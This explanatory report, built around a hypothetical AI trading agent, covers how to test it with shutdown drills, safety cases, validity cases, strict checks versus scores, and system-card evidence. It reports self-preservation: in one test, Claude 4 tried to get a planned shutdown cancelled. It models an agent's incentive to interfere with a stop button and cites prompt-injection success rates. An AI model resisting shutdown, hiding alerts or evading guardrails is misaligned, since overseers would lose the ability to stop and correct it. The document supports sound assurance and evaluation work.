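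### Starting again

Shutting down an agent completely can still leave clients worse off. If the trading firm shuts down its agent in a falling market, someone has to manage the positions it leaves behind. Lu recommends that where a service must continue, a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. Before restarting the agent, the firm must check its configuration and review any saved state it will reuse. Otherwise the agent may read the same faulty instructions and resume the same behaviour.

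The AI Kill Switch Act could require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The trading firm would have to test that earlier version separately.

The firm may also lose its agent because of someone else's decision. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a new classifier to block the known way around its safeguards, it restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. A customer that had only practised shutting down the agent itself would have had no practice at losing the model without warning. The firm could test whether staff can take over by cutting off the model during a simulated trading day.

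### Conduct before the order

Passing the fuller drill gives the firm good evidence that, for the version and workload tested, the shutdown mechanism works and nothing on the checked list was left running. Unless the switch was disconnected and the model had a chance to disobey, the result is not evidence that the model complies with shutdown orders. Unless staff had to notice an unannounced fault and decide for themselves what to do, it doesn't support a claim that they would order a shutdown in time. It supports a claim about recovery only if the drill included the handover and the restart.

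A shutdown drill gives no direct evidence about what the agent did before the order to stop. Timing starts when the supervisor gives that order, and an agent could break its mandate for three weeks and still halt in 40 seconds.

A drill also can't show whether the agent would try to prevent the order. Thorstad treats shutting down on request and not trying to prevent the request as separate requirements. In an Anthropic test, for example, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it tried to get the shutdown cancelled before it had received any order to shut down.

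A model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, helps explain why drills miss this. Suppose that someone will press the stop button with probability $g$ if the agent leaves it alone, and with a lower probability $f$ if the agent interferes. In a simple version, the agent values carrying on at $u$ and stopping at $s$, and cares only about those results. Its gain from interfering is

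$$(g - f)(u - s)$$

This is positive whenever the agent would rather carry on. Thornley proves a more general result from weaker assumptions about preferences. In an unannounced drill, however, the testers have already decided to give the order, and the agent can't change that. Both $g$ and $f$ are 1, so the gain is zero whatever the agent prefers, and the testers can't tell from the drill whether the agent would interfere if it could.

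Agents don't have to behave like the one in this model. Thorstad compares them to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop. That agent would pass the drill, but so would one that obeys every order it receives while trying to limit how many it receives.

To tell them apart, the firm would need a test that starts before anyone decides on a shutdown. It could let the agent discover, in a sandbox, that a supervisor is considering one, and watch what the agent does before the decision. Evidence about the 21 days of live trading has to come from the records of those days, including the orders the guardrails rejected and any alerts the agent could have hidden from its supervisors.

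## Matching each piece of evidence to its claim

The trading firm has three results, and the phrase "under control" covers five claims. Before telling clients anything, the firm has to work out which result supports which claim and what it must assume to connect them. Engineers in other industries usually do this by writing a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases were first formally introduced in the UK. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), people now write them for cars that use machine learning, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out one method for building them. In this method, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains, an argument is a rule that connects evidence to a claim. "Side claims" state the assumptions behind the argument, and "defeaters" record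 doubts about any part of the case. The trading firm's case for its permissions might look like this:

- **Claim:** the live agent can't get a forbidden order to the broker.
- **Evidence:** in a sandbox, the agent refused 300 out of 300 forbidden requests.
- **Argument:** the live agent will treat forbidden requests as the tested agent did.
- **Side claims:** the live system runs the same gate with the same rules, every order passes through it, the 300 requests resemble those that people will send, and the scorer would have noticed a failure.
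- **Defeater:** the agent's browser may still be logged in to the broker.

When a safety case doesn't state how a test supports a wider claim, it is usually missing side claims. If the firm wrote down only the claim and the evidence, a reader could confirm every refusal and still have no reason to believe the claim. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) makes the general point that confidence in a conclusion depends on the justification for the inference as well as on the premises. If the firm also writes down the four side claims, an engineer can check whether each one is true.

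*Assurance 2.0* also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a similar idea to additional evidence, which counts for more if it is surprising or different in kind given the evidence already collected. If $E_1$ is the existing evidence and $E_2$ the new evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

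$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

Suppose that after its 300 refusals the firm assigns a probability of 0.60 to the claim that no route lets a forbidden order through. It could send another 300 requests from the same templates. The agent would certainly pass if the claim were true, but it would also pass 98% of the time if the claim were false, so a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.605. The firm could instead hire attackers who would find a route 80% of the time if one existed. If they found nothing, the probability would rise to about 0.88.

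A safety case can also look complete when nobody understands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that deadlines and AI-written documents make this more likely. It proposes that whoever approves a system should show that they can explain the case, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They should also list what they don't understand. For example, the trading firm could ask its manager to predict what happens to queued orders when the agent's limit falls. The proposal is at an early stage, and its developers have not yet tried such tests on real decision-makers.

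### Who has to show what

The trading firm can't fill in the whole case alone, because its supplier knows more about the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "validity case" that divides the work. The proposal concerns AI systems that make claims about people, so applying it to control tests extends it.

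One of their examples is an employer whose model predicts whether a worker will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer plans to reject low scorers automatically. Accurate predictions for past employees wouldn't show that the model measures diligence, or that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment. The employer has to justify each of these claims separately.

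In a validity case, the provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and its known limitations. The deployer shows that this evidence applies to its own setting and to the decisions it makes. An assessor examines whether the evidence supports the intended use. For the trading agent, the provider would report how the model responds to forbidden requests, and the firm would be responsible for evidence about the harness, the permissions and the live accounts. The assessor would compare this evidence with what the firm tells clients. Mukundan and colleagues want an independent assessor if the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review. The last condition probably applies to a firm that earns fees from the agent.

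This division of work requires the supplier's cooperation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide one.

Mukundan and colleagues object to averaging the parts of an assessment into one risk score, because strong evidence on one dimension could hide a serious weakness on another. The firm might have an excellent sample of forbidden requests, for instance, but that wouldn't help if the refusals came from a gate that the live system lacks. They describe four possible findings, and the trading firm could face any of them:

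1. **The claim has no defensible meaning.** The firm must reword or withdraw it. "Under control" belongs here.
2. **The claim has a meaning, but the evidence is insufficient.** The firm must get more evidence, narrow the use or hold back. The claim that it can stop the agent completely is an example.
3. **The evidence supports a bounded use.** The firm may rely on the claim only for that use, and must monitor it. Its claim about refusing requests like the 300 could qualify.
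4. **The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails.** The firm must stop relying on the claim and reconsider decisions it has already made. This would apply if the broker's records showed a forbidden order.

Nobody yet knows whether validity cases would improve decisions. Mukundan and colleagues say that the proposal needs testing and that a completed template alone provides no assurance.

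### The dispute over a single score

A single score would help with deciding whether to release an agent, because the decision is yes or no and someone eventually has to combine the evidence to make it. It would also help buyers compare products, since few will have time to read ten safety cases.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes such a score. Bousetouane is at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the score. He argues that technical teams produce behavioural scores and governance teams keep checklists, but the person responsible for deployment gets nothing that connects the two. His index combines four scores from 0 to 100, for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's ability to govern it. It takes their geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does.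 An agent with three scores of 95 and one of 20 would average 76, but its geometric mean would be 64.

The index also has "hard blocks". For example, a critical safety failure caps the result below the level needed to release the agent, whatever its other scores. Bousetouane reports that the index helped separate higher-risk from lower-risk agents in healthcare and finance, although the test cases came from the same company's software.

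Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that no score should authorise an action when a mandatory check has failed or its result is unknown. To test this, he constructed 174 changes that a coding agent might propose to a set of files. Half were faulty, for example because they wrote outside the permitted folder, contained a hidden password or silenced a test. The other half were sound changes of similar kinds. Every decision rule judged all 174 changes.

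One rule accepted a change only if it passed every check. Another added up weighted warning signs and refused the change if the total reached 0.6. That threshold and the weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) came from a software vendor's introductory example. With these settings, no single warning sign could cause the rule to refuse a change. Zabolotnii also looked for the settings that would have worked best in hindsight. In a second set of 124 cases, a model from another company wrote the changes without seeing the checks.

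| Rule | Faulty changes accepted, first set | Sound changes refused, first set | Faulty changes accepted, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 | 35 of 79 |
| Weighted score, vendor's example settings | 80 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 78 of 79 |
| Weighted score, best settings in hindsight | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 | 35 of 79 |

The best score and the strict rule made identical decisions. Zabolotnii proves that, if each warning sign is either present or absent and each appears alone in at least one case, this happens exactly when

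$$0 < \tau \le \min_i w_i$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $w_i$ are the weights. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one warning sign causes a refusal. If it is higher than some weight, a change with only that warning sign gets through. A score can therefore be as safe as the strict rule, but only if its settings prevent good results from offsetting a bad one.

The zeros for the first set make the checks look better than they are. In an earlier run, the strict rule let through seven of 24 changes that needed human review, and Zabolotnii then improved the checks using the same cases. The second set is a fairer test. Some of the 35 accepted changes involved faults that the checks weren't designed to catch, but the checks still missed 16 of 62 within their intended scope. Both rules missed the same ones, since no way of combining results can make up for a missing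 check. An earlier version of the paper reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies, and Zabolotnii rebuilt the set.

The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because Bousetouane's hard blocks also prevent a good average from excusing a critical failure. A buyer could reasonably use a score to rank agents that have passed every mandatory check, if the seller also publishes the separate results. A company can make the yes-or-no decision without a score by requiring a minimum result for each property. It still needs agreement on which checks are mandatory, which neither a score nor Zabolotnii's rule can provide.

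### What developers report now

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines how measurements become public claims in these documents. In 2024, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of its GPT-4o model as medium. According to Samadi, the model's text had only just crossed the threshold from low risk, and its voice hadn't crossed it. AI-written articles and AI chatbots were not more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of 12 comparisons. Samadi doesn't accuse OpenAI of overclaiming, because the card contains these details, but is concerned that a one-word label reaches more people than the evidence behind it.

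Evidence that a safeguard makes a single attack less likely to succeed does not support the claim that it always reduces the risk. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Samadi reports that when the model operated a computer in its extended-thinking mode, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attack from 12.0% to 8.0%. When attackers had 200 attempts, however, at least one succeeded in 42.9% of cases without the safeguards and 50.0% with them. Anthropic published both pairs of figures.

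Google DeepMind found a similar problem in its own results. Attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When researchers adapted their attacks to Gemini 2.5, one method succeeded 94.6% of the time. Based on these results, DeepMind warned against relying on fixed attacks.

These cards at least include enough detail for Samadi to criticise them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, looked at how often public reports of test results include that much detail. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, used them to design a standard record for results, and applied it to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models.

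For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. On 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders reported, developers supplied none of these settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% on average. Of all pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set. These figures describe public reporting of benchmarks, so developers may hold the missing settings privately, and records of control tests may be better or worse.

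Even a complete list of settings may not show why an agent did something. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a measure of whether the records of a test are sufficient to reconstruct the decision that a claim is about. It covers eight properties, including what action the agent took, who authorised it, what a monitor could see and whether the agent might have known it was in a test. The score for property $p$ is the share of the required items that the record contains:

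$$r_p = \frac{|\text{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}$$

Permissions have four required items: the action requested, the verdict, the rule applied and the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. If the trading firm logged only each request and the word "refused", it would have two of the four and score 0.5. The main summary score for a claim is the lowest score among the properties it depends on, so detailed records of one property can't make up for missing records of another.

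In a demonstration using a simpler 12-item version, four sets of records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. None contained enough information to rerun a decision under changed conditions. Solozobov used a small collection of existing records and only one real evaluation harness, so these scores aren't typical values for the field. The scores also measure the quality of an agent's records, which can be excellent even when the agent behaves badly.

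### A form for a bounded claim

A firm can avoid much of this trouble by giving the same seven details with every claim:

- the system, including the versions of the model, harness and permission rules;
- the property;
- the conditions of the test;
- the result, with its denominator;
- the bound that the result puts on failures, or its margin of error;
- neighbouring properties that the firm didn't test;
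- events that would void the claim.

The trading firm could then replace "under control" with the following statement. The version number, date and templates are invented, like the firm.

> This statement covers version 4 of the agent, with the permission rules of 1 September. In a sandbox, the agent refused all 300 forbidden requests, which staff wrote from 12 templates. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on such requests is below 1% if all 300 count as independent, or below 22% if each template counts once. The firm does not know whether the model or a guardrail refused them. The agent also traded real money for 21 days and gained 6%. If its daily returns typically vary by four percentage points, the margin of error runs from a loss of 30% to a gain of 42%, so this result is not evidence of skill. In one drill, the agent stopped within 40 seconds of a supervisor's order, but one success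 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and the firm did not check for open orders, working passwords or scheduled tasks. The firm has not tested whether permitted trades follow the client's mandate and market rules, or whether the agent looks for ways round its limits. This statement lapses if anyone changes the model, harness, permissions or accounts, if markets become much more volatile than in those 21 days, or if a forbidden order reaches the broker.

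Clients may find this less attractive than "under control", and a competitor may keep using the vaguer phrase. But a client or regulator can check each sentence, and the firm will know when it has to withdraw one. The last paragraph also needs to affect how the system runs. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a limitation stated only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do. The firm could set its harness to restrict the agent to proposing trades whenever one of these events occurs, much as Shajari's prototype does.

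### Three tests against five claims

The table compares the firm's three results with the five claims in its original phrase. "Direct" means the firm tested the property itself, however weakly. "Partial" means it tested only part of the property. "None" means the result would be about as likely if the claim were false.

| Claim | 300 refusals | 6% gain in 21 days | One shutdown drill |
|---|---|---|---|
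| The agent cannot exceed its permissions | **Direct:** covers requests like the 300 | **None:** a profit figure doesn't show whether an order broke a limit | **None:** the drill included no forbidden requests |
| Its permitted trades obey its mandate and market rules | **None:** every request was forbidden | **None:** an improper trade can make money | **None:** nobody examined any trades |
| Its strategy will go on making money | **None:** refusing requests isn't skill at trading | **Direct:** but luck could easily explain the gain | **None:** stopping has no bearing on future returns |
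| It can be stopped completely and in time | **None:** an agent with a broken stop switch would pass almost as often | **None:** nobody gave an order to stop | **Partial:** the agent stopped once, but nobody checked what it left behind |
| It does not try to get round its limits | **None:** a guardrail may have done the refusing | **None:** profit doesn't reveal blocked attempts | **None:** the agent couldn't prevent an order already given |

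Some of these entries depend on how the firm built its system. For example, if the stop command works through the permissions gate, the refusals would give partial support to the claim about stopping. The firm already has the broker's records, so it could improve the middle column with little extra work. Checking every live order against the agent's permissions would give partial support to the first claim, and checking the same orders against the mandate would give direct support to the second.

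None of the five claims has enough support yet for the firm to make it without qualification. Each needs a different test:

- **Permissions.** The fuller permissions test, with requests from people who didn't write the original templates, followed by attackers looking for a way past the gate.
- **Mandate and market rules.** A review of the live orders, then sessions in a simulated market with surveillance.
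- **Future profit.** Later returns from one version chosen in advance. This could take years, so the firm may prefer to drop the claim.
- **Stopping.** The firm should interrupt busy agents without warning and have a separate program look for anything they left behind. Some drills should begin with a hidden fault, so that staff have to notice it and decide to act. It would take 59 clean drills to bring the bound on the failure rate below 5%.
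- **Not trying to get round its limits.** A sandbox test with the guardrail off and a chance to prevent a planned shutdown, along with a search of the live logs for blocked attempts.
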